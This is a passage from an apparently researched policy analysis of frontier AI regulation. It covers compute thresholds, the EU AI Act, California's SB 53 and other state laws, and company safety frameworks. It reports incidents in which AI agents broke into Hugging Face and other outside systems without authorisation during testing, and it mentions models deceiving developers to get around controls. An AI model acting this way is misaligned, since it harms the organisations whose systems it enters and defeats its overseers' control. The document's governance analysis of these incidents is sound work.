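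Distillation trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, so the small model gains some of the larger one's ability without repeating its training. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but California's has no explicit rule on them, as JD Supra notes. The amended New York definition doesn't either. A company could use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and take on the resulting duties, while a competitor that distilled that model with a hundredth of the compute had none.

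Reinforcement learning complicates the compute count mainly when one company trains a model and another improves it. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second company uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning. The total is above SB 53's threshold of 10^26, but the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", and neither company used that much. On a literal reading, the strongest version of the model might have no frontier developer.

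South Korea's draft rules, by contrast, would place every duty for a model on the company whose "substantial modification" brings it within the law. BSA (2026), a software lobby whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected in August that such a company cannot assess risks from the original training because it has no access to the training data or the original test results. The original developer, which has both, would have no duties. BSA has an interest in lighter duties, but the objection is sound. BSA would limit the modifying company's duties to the risks its own changes create. That is fair to the company but leaves nobody responsible for the other risks, so the law would also need to make the original developer share what it knows.

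The same draft counts data preparation and fine-tuning towards the total, but lets developers leave out computing that did not "substantially contribute" to performance. BSA complains that the draft doesn't define this phrase. Two companies with identical training runs could report different totals, and a company just above the threshold would have an incentive to leave out enough computing to fall below it.

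### Gains that do not come from the base model

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call these improvements "non-model gains" and argue that rules based on a model's training and pre-release tests become less effective as the gains grow. They describe three main sources of these gains.

The most direct is using more compute when the model runs. A model often gives better answers if it writes longer chains of reasoning, or makes many attempts and combines them. With one such technique, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

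None of this counts towards a training threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the 200-billion-parameter model above needs 10^18 FLOP to generate 2.5 million tokens, less than a ten-millionth of what its training took. One user can afford that, and a regulator who looks only at the training run won't see it.

The second source is the system around the model, such as tools, detailed instructions and teams of agents that check each other's work. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first of its kind to find a previously unknown flaw in real software. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Anthropic's Claude Code and used it for espionage. These systems cost little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a published design.

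The third is access to restricted assets, such as classified data on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. If that held for a dangerous task, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26. But few people hold such assets, and most of those people work for governments.

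The paper also considers future models that keep learning after release. A model tested in March could be quite different by June, and its compute total at release would then be a poor guide to the model in use.

One objection is that the base model still limits what any of these methods can do. Big Sleep and most other striking examples used models at or near the frontier, so a rule on frontier models would have covered the cases that mattered. Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model remains important, but reply that cheaper gains let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if only frontier models reach the highest level.

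Their evidence supports this reply better than it supports any claim that small models have caught up. OpenAI's o3-mini was itself a small model and was already behind the frontier when Qwen3 matched it, and similar benchmark scores don't establish that two models would be equally helpful in making biological weapons. *Position* presents an argument without new measurements, and it acknowledges that nobody yet measures these gains well. The most likely effect is a delay, after which an uncovered model with enough computing and good tools may be able to do what only a covered model can do this year. That still matters for a danger such as a pandemic, which would be no more acceptable if the model that helped cause it were a year old.

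Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some responsibility moved from model developers to others. Their suggestions include giving duties to companies whose products are much more capable than the models inside them. The state laws currently do the opposite. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer in New York. This exempts thousands of harmless products, but also a firm that turns a licensed model into an exceptional hacking tool. Goemans and colleagues admit that identifying the few systems that matter would be hard.

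The paper also suggests that cloud companies look for unusual surges in customers' computing. A surge alone is weak evidence of misuse, since legitimate security researchers also run large searches for flaws. Inspecting what customers do also raises serious privacy problems. Combining a surge with other signs of misuse would be more informative, but the paper treats this only as a subject for research.

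### Capability thresholds

If the concern is what a model can do, regulators could measure its capabilities instead of its training compute. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls compute thresholds blunt and prefers oversight based on performance. A capability threshold would cover a small but capable model and exempt a large, harmless one. Anthropic's proposal also allows for a capability threshold in future, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

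Using a capability threshold as a first filter is circular, though, because regulators need the filter to decide which models to test, but they must test a model to know whether it meets the threshold. The test results also come too late for duties that should begin before training, such as protecting the weights. And a developer has a reason not to try hard for a high score if that score would bring expensive duties.

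Goemans and colleagues suggest that, since nobody can find a model's absolute limit, testers should estimate what people with given resources could get it to do in a given time. For example, a test might examine what three graduate students could do with a model, $10,000 of computing and a month. Specifying these limits makes tests easier to repeat and compare, but someone still has to choose them, and attackers may have more people, money and time.

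Compute and capability work better together as criteria than either does alone. Developers of models above a low compute threshold could have to run a short, standard set of tests, and a worrying score could lead to a full examination whatever the model's size. The tests would have to be cheap enough for a small developer and hard to game, and no such set is widely trusted yet. Even so, this approach would have a better chance of catching a model like R1 than a single high threshold.

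### Rules on companies

Another approach, which Goemans and colleagues call entity governance, is to regulate the organisation rather than the individual model. Once a company is large enough, its duties cover how it handles risk in general, including its unreleased models and any new tools it builds around old ones. This approach deals well with non-model gains inside a company, because a rule could require a fresh review whenever the company lets a model compute for much longer or gives it powerful new tools, even if the model hasn't changed.

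Revenue and research spending are also easier to verify than FLOP, since accountants already audit them. The state laws add up the revenue of companies under common control, so a developer can't avoid the rules by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

The state laws and Anthropic's proposal are hybrids, because they apply a company-size test only to developers that have also crossed a compute threshold. This excludes a supermarket chain that trains a modest model for its own warehouses, but it also excludes an efficient developer that stays below the threshold, however large the company is.

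A rule based only on the company would have gaps too. Goemans and colleagues note that it works poorly for open-weight models and for development spread among many people, where no single organisation is responsible. A licensing rule could protect established companies from new ones. Companies might also set up the required committees and write the required documents without becoming more careful.

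### Revising the thresholds

Fixed numbers go out of date, so most of these rules provide for review. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. New York's office will report recommended updates yearly from 2028, and the Illinois bill provided for the same from 2029. In all three states, the legislature decides whether to make the changes. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold itself. South Korea's figure is in a decree, which the government can change without a new statute. BSA expects a South Korean working group that began in March 2026 to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right measure. Anthropic proposes a review by a government agency at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion.

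The choice between recommending and deciding matters because of the time involved. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, a threshold that is meant to keep catching that capability after t months must fall to

T × 2^(−t/h)

where T is the original threshold. Suppose h is eight months. A year's wait for the review and another for the legislature make 24 months, or three halvings, so a threshold of 10^26 should by then be 1.25 × 10^25. An agency that could act at the end of the first year would need to lower it only to about 3.5 × 10^25, and fewer models would have slipped through in the meantime.

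A compute threshold meant to cover only the frontier has to rise as the leading developers use more compute, but one meant to cover a dangerous ability has to fall as more efficient training makes that ability achievable with less compute. SB 53 directs its reviewers to make sure that "frontier model" still applies to models "at the frontier" and "large developer" to well-resourced companies. If they follow this instruction, they could raise the threshold and exempt models just as capable as the ones that first worried the legislature.

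Raising the threshold as the frontier advances makes sense if the purpose is to learn about new dangers, since those will usually appear at the frontier first. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, unless society's defences have improved in the meantime. A legislature could use a rising threshold for reporting on new capabilities and a fixed capability threshold for dangers it already understands.

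### Capable small developers

Small developers with capable models are the hardest case for all of these approaches. Compute thresholds miss them if they train efficiently, and revenue thresholds exclude them by design. An agency can lower the thresholds, but then the rules also cover many small companies that pose no danger and for which the fixed costs of compliance are heaviest. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

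Because legislation takes so long, a power to designate individual models is a better safeguard, and the European Commission already has one. It lets a regulator keep the general threshold high and still act on a small developer when there is specific evidence, such as an alarming test result. The power needs clear criteria and a right of appeal, or small companies won't know what to expect. It also works only if someone examines the model in time. Designation after release may be soon enough for a small developer that sells access through its own servers, but it would be too late for an open-weight model.

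## What tiered laws now require

Tiered laws impose very different duties on developers that meet their thresholds. The European Union requires these developers to test their most capable models, reduce the risks they find and open their records to a regulator. California mainly requires them to publish a safety plan and follow it. The two laws also differ in how far duties rise with risk and how quickly officials can change those duties.

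### The EU AI Act's two structures

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by their use and places separate duties on the general-purpose models underlying them. Suppose one company trains a frontier model and offers it to the public as a chatbot, and a second company licenses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs.

The Act sorts uses into four categories. It prohibits a few practices outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways. If the hiring tool judged applicants' emotions from their faces during video interviews, it would be illegal, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work, with narrow exceptions. High-risk uses are legal but heavily regulated, and include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The Act imposes transparency duties for chatbots and systems that generate realistic images or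 video. It adds no duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

The ranking tool is high-risk. Its maker will have to manage risks throughout the tool's life, check its data for bias, keep logs, and design it so that a person can overrule it. The maker can assess its own compliance, since the Act doesn't require an outside inspection of hiring software. An employer that uses the tool will have to put competent people in charge of it and tell applicants that it is being used.

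As a product, the chatbot only has to tell users that they are talking to AI. That is a light duty for a system that might help someone make a biological weapon, so the Act's rules on models matter more here. Under Article 53, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The developer must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, including the maker of the hiring tool.

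Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold poses such risk. The developer must try to make the model misbehave in tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's list of systemic risks includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

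This division gives each duty to a company that can carry it out. A firm that makes hiring software cannot test a frontier model's knowledge of virology, and the model's developer cannot know whether an employer rejects everyone the tool ranks below tenth place.

### A timetable that slipped

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
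| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

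The European Union made the postponements in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the hiring rules would have applied. The regulation attributes the postponements to late technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

This is a fair reason to delay, because a company cannot follow a standard that nobody has written. But in the meantime, applicants rejected by a biased tool will go without the protection the Act promised them.

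A grace period extends the delay for some products. If a company lawfully sells a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change. A competitor that launches an identical tool after that date must comply at once. This rewards companies for launching early and may discourage them from making significant improvements, which would trigger the full set of duties. The advantage may not last long for software that needs frequent changes.

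The amendment did not change the main duties for general-purpose models, so the chatbot's developer has had duties for its model since August 2025. But most of the duties for the hiring tool's maker will not apply until the end of 2027.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not explain how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission explains that the third, on safety and security, concerns only the few whose models pose systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

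A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, define risk tiers by what its models can do, and decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each model it releases, it reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also report serious incidents, with shorter deadlines for worse harms. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious damage to property.

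The developer thus still sets its own tier boundaries, but it has to explain them to a regulator that can reject the explanation. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that it complies in some other adequate way. The Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they give signatories no legal presumption of compliance.

### What the Commission can now do

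Until August 2026, the AI Office could ask developers for help but could not compel them. Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model only in June, after the EU had asked for months, according to The Next Web.

The Commission can now demand documents. It can also evaluate a model under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, warns that refusing a request for information or access may itself lead to enforcement.

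The AI Office has few people for this work. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the European Parliament in spring 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Office to systemic risks and held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. Enforcement may also strain relations with the United States. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs.

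The Commission nevertheless used its powers quickly. By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

The main test came from two cases that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen said the first requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and the monitoring of use.

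On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### The dispute over research

Both incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

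The argument for exemption is that the Act's definition of a "general-purpose AI model" excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If the models in these tests fit that description, their developers had no duties under Article 55 for what those models did.

The case for enforcement rests on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce risks that "may stem from the development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Defenders of the exemption can reply that the word would still cover flaws that arise in development and cause harm after release.

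Whether the law applies may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale, because the definition excludes only models not yet on the market. This exemption makes sense for a student's prototype, but it is harder to justify for a test in which agents attack another company's computers, since the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the attacker's model is on sale. If the exemption covers such tests, Europe's strictest duties will not apply during some of the period when loss of control is most likely to first appear.

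The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty depends on one uncertain definition. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so an agent that breaks into a system but does little damage may not qualify. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Such near misses are often the most useful evidence a regulator can get, because they reveal a weakness before it causes great harm.

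Companies also have to notice an incident before they can report it. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 publicly recorded AI incidents and found that the organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24. The true share is probably higher, because problems that companies find and fix privately rarely enter a public database.

### Three state laws built on disclosure

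Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, while smaller companies above the compute threshold need only publish a shorter report. The law also protects employees who reveal serious dangers.

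SB 53 also covers some use of models before release, which EU law may not cover because of its research exemption. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

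New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar framework requirements but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares this deadline with the rules elsewhere. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, adds the most important new duty by requiring large developers to pay for an annual independent audit from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first such requirement in any state.

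None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards but requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

This gives developers an incentive to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model, while another's promises only a review by its own staff. If both are in a hurry and rely on their own staff, the first breaks the law and the second complies. Publishing the frameworks counters this incentive, since journalists, customers and legislators can see who promises little, but that pressure is weaker than a legal minimum.

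Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law also has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits should help, but an auditor who checks a developer against its own framework can confirm only that the developer followed it, however little it requires.

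California's maximum fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the second company up to 600 times as much. A violation might still hurt a company's reputation or help someone who sues it.

OpenAI, which these laws regulate, supports their common elements. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), lists these elements as published frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He wants other states to adopt them and leave highly technical reviews to the federal government. Matching laws would spare developers some unnecessary paperwork. They would also suit a company that prefers disclosure to stricter controls, because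 a state that wanted stricter controls would be departing from the common model.

### The first year of SB 53

The best defence of this approach is that disclosure produces the evidence legislators need to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes this case. It describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, while giving government ways to check their claims.

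Carnegie points out that several dangers became documented in the year after SB 53 passed, including models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. It concludes that California still needs to build more capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. It adds that work remains on implementing the law, such as deciding how much detail frameworks should contain and which incident reports need attention first.

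Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law: one writer to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives the incident reports. The people judging the system therefore overlap with the people running it. This doesn't make the conclusions wrong, and the report is frank about the law's limits.

In October the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, published a comparison of the three state laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Like OpenAI, it describes the laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Supporters and critics of SB 53 thus largely agree about what it does but disagree about whether that is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues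 that it is not, because managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated abilities and verified compliance, whereas SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions". The analysis notes that SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required audits and could have prohibited some releases.

Outsiders can't yet tell how well incident reporting works. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027. Some secrecy is justified, since attackers could learn from a detailed report how to repeat an incident. But in the law's first year, the public has depended on what companies chose to reveal, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about their summer incidents.

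SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer was not running a test designed to provoke it. An agent that hacked an outside company without injuring anyone might fit neither description.

California has already begun to add to the law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further statutes, neither of which requires developers to be audited. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. In September 2026 the governor ordered agencies to speed up this work and to recommend, by 16 November, whether to require independent verification, auditors inside companies,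 emergency shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. State officials also seem to think disclosure is not enough, since they are considering these measures so soon.

### Accountability after harm

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

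A claim of this kind could go further than SB 53, which lets the state enforce a safety framework only by showing that a company broke its own promises. A court deciding whether safeguards were adequate has to compare them with what a responsible company would have done, whatever the company had promised. If California wins on that ground, other developers will have a reason to do more than their own frameworks require.

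Lawsuits after harm also don't require anyone to predict a danger, because the court considers one that has already appeared. Developers remain free to experiment and pay damages only if they were careless. California's voluntary audits fit this approach, since an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a developer's liability in a later lawsuit.

A lawsuit can take years, and the technology may change several times before it ends. Liability also deters companies only from causing losses they could pay for. If a court awarded $1 million for each death in a pandemic that killed a million people, the bill would be $1 trillion, and almost any company would go bankrupt before paying it. Because a company can lose no more than everything it owns, it has too little financial reason to prevent a disaster that large. Liability is therefore useful alongside rules on cyberattacks, but it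 would not adequately replace rules on pandemics.

### China and South Korea

China requires more before release than the American states do, but its main concern is the content AI generates. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also prohibit discrimination, protect personal data and require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

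A Chinese company would therefore need to satisfy officials before launching the chatbot. The measures do not apply to models that companies develop and use without offering them to the public, so they leave the same gap around internal use as the EU's research exemption may. A system that screens models for forbidden political content could also screen them for help with weapons, but a model that passes the political test may still fail the weapons test.

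South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, looks more like the EU's. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI. "High-impact" systems, such as tools for hiring or approving loans, need human oversight, a risk management plan and a way to explain results. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for responding to incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea's rules for hiring tools therefore took effect almost two years earlier than Europe's, but with very little penalty for ignoring them.

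### Do duties rise with risk, and can they change quickly?

The EU AI Act's main strength is that its duties increase with risk. Hiring tools face more duties than chatbots, and chatbots more than spam filters. General-purpose models with systemic risk also face more duties than ordinary ones. But the systemic-risk category is broad. Article 55 lists the same duties for a model barely above the compute threshold as for one that has shown it can help make a biological weapon. Any finer division comes from the Code of Practice and developers' own tiers.

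Under the American state laws, duties rise mainly with the size of the company. If a large developer's tests reveal a dangerous ability, the laws impose no additional duty to strengthen its safeguards unless its own framework contains one.

On speed, much depends on which part of a law needs changing:

| Law | Quickest way to change the detailed duties | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Revise the Code of Practice, or amend the compute threshold and technical annexes | The Commission, though Parliament and member states can block some amendments |
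| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Revise a safety framework | The developer |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Amend the government's decree | The government |
| China's measures | Issue new measures or technical standards | Regulators |

Changing the core of any of these laws takes longer. The Digital Omnibus took effect a little over eight months after the Commission proposed it, which is fast for the EU. California bills usually take effect the following January. Moses notes that making one apply sooner generally requires a two-thirds vote or passing it through the budget process, although the governor can also use an executive order.

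The ability to change rules quickly is useful only if it can make them stricter as well as looser. The EU's fastest major change to its AI law mostly postponed duties, although it also added bans on sexual abuse material. Under the American state laws, a developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. SB 53 requires the developer to publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days, but does not require the new version to be as protective as the old one. How well these laws work therefore depends a good deal on what companies have promised to do as their models become more dangerous.

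## Company promises to tighten safeguards as capabilities grow

Most of the leading developers' promises are if-then commitments, meaning that the developer will adopt a stated safeguard, or stop, if a stated capability or risk appears. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, a developer whose model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to make sure that ordinary users could not easily get that help. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, which had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023.

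A complete commitment has six steps:

1. Name a threat, such as a novice who wants to spread a deadly virus.
2. Decide which capability would make the threat real, such as giving significant help to someone with only an undergraduate science degree.
3. Test for early signs of that capability, such as skill at correcting a beginner's laboratory mistakes.
4. Leave a safety margin, so that the warning comes before the model is dangerous.
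5. Apply the safeguard, which here means filtering dangerous requests and protecting the model's weights from theft.
6. Stop training or release if the safeguard is not ready.

The safety margin has proved especially hard to set. Anthropic's first policy measured it in effective compute, or training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and the tests were meant to give warning while the danger was still a sixfold increase away. If a model narrowly passed one round, the next would therefore come before it reached the dangerous level.

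A margin in compute also has to last long enough for people to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustration in which effective compute grows 9-fold in a year at the ordinary pace of progress and 81-fold at double that pace. A sixfold margin lasts about ten months at the ordinary pace but only about five at the faster one, so a company that tested every six months could go from a clean result to a dangerous model without warning.

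Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support such a precise number. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its notes on the policy's revisions that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin.

### Why people who disagree can accept the same promise

Suppose a company promises to add a $50 million safeguard if its models cross a capability threshold. Someone who sees a 90% chance of that happening within two years expects the promise to cost $45 million, while someone who sees a 2% chance expects it to cost $1 million. Both can accept the promise without agreeing on the date, because it provides protection if the danger arrives and costs almost nothing if it doesn't.

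They still have to agree on the threshold and on a test for it, and somebody has to pay for the testing either way. The agreement is easiest to reach while the threshold seems far off. Once a model is about to cross it, the $50 million becomes a real expense, and a company may see rivals who will not be paying it.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

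*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve safety frameworks, found conditions for halting development in eight of them. The frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none. All twelve explained how the company could update its framework.

### How the three main frameworks work

Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all follow the if-then pattern to some degree:

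| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and misalignment |
| Levels | A separate threshold for each danger, with two for weapons | "High" and "Critical" | Critical capability levels, plus "tracked" levels in some areas |
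| Tests | No fixed list; a risk report every three to six months must argue the case | Automated tests, then closer study by experts where needed | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment |
| Safeguards | Filters and security for weapons risks; monitoring and security research for automated research | Before release at High, and during development at Critical | Security levels, and a safety case before wide release |
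| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie safeguards to capability levels. Anthropic used to do the same through "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required controls. It now considers such lists too rigid for future models, and instead promises to publish its reasons for believing the risks are acceptable. A written argument can cover dangers that would be left off a checklist, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when the company has broken its promise.

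Anthropic also separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to maintain its filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the industry be able to protect them from theft by the most capable attackers, including states, but says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

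The other two frameworks also leave much to the companies' judgement. According to the critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI generally doesn't specify how confident it must be that a safeguard works. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment of that company's framework, welcomes the tracked levels but describes the new governance section as thin and outside accountability as limited. Some monitoring tools that Google DeepMind's framework relies on are still in development, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

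### What happened to the promise to pause

The three companies revised these frameworks at least eleven times between February 2025 and July 2026:

| Date | Framework | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Added security recommendations and an approach to deceptive models |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Split the automated research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
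| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Dropped persuasion as a tracked danger; added a clause on rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Added harmful manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Replaced the promise to pause with risk reports, public goals and promises that depend on rivals |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
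| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Added tracked levels and a governance section |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Let the company's trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Revised the automated research threshold; limited who must see fully unredacted risk reports |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made the largest change. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, confirm that the old policy contained a commitment to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay only if a model crosses the automated research threshold and one of two conditions holds. Either Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon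 have such a model, or it has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or is about to, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. This situation is likely, and it is probably the most dangerous of the three because each company has the least time and the most reason to skip precautions. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

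Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping the promise had caused that harm.

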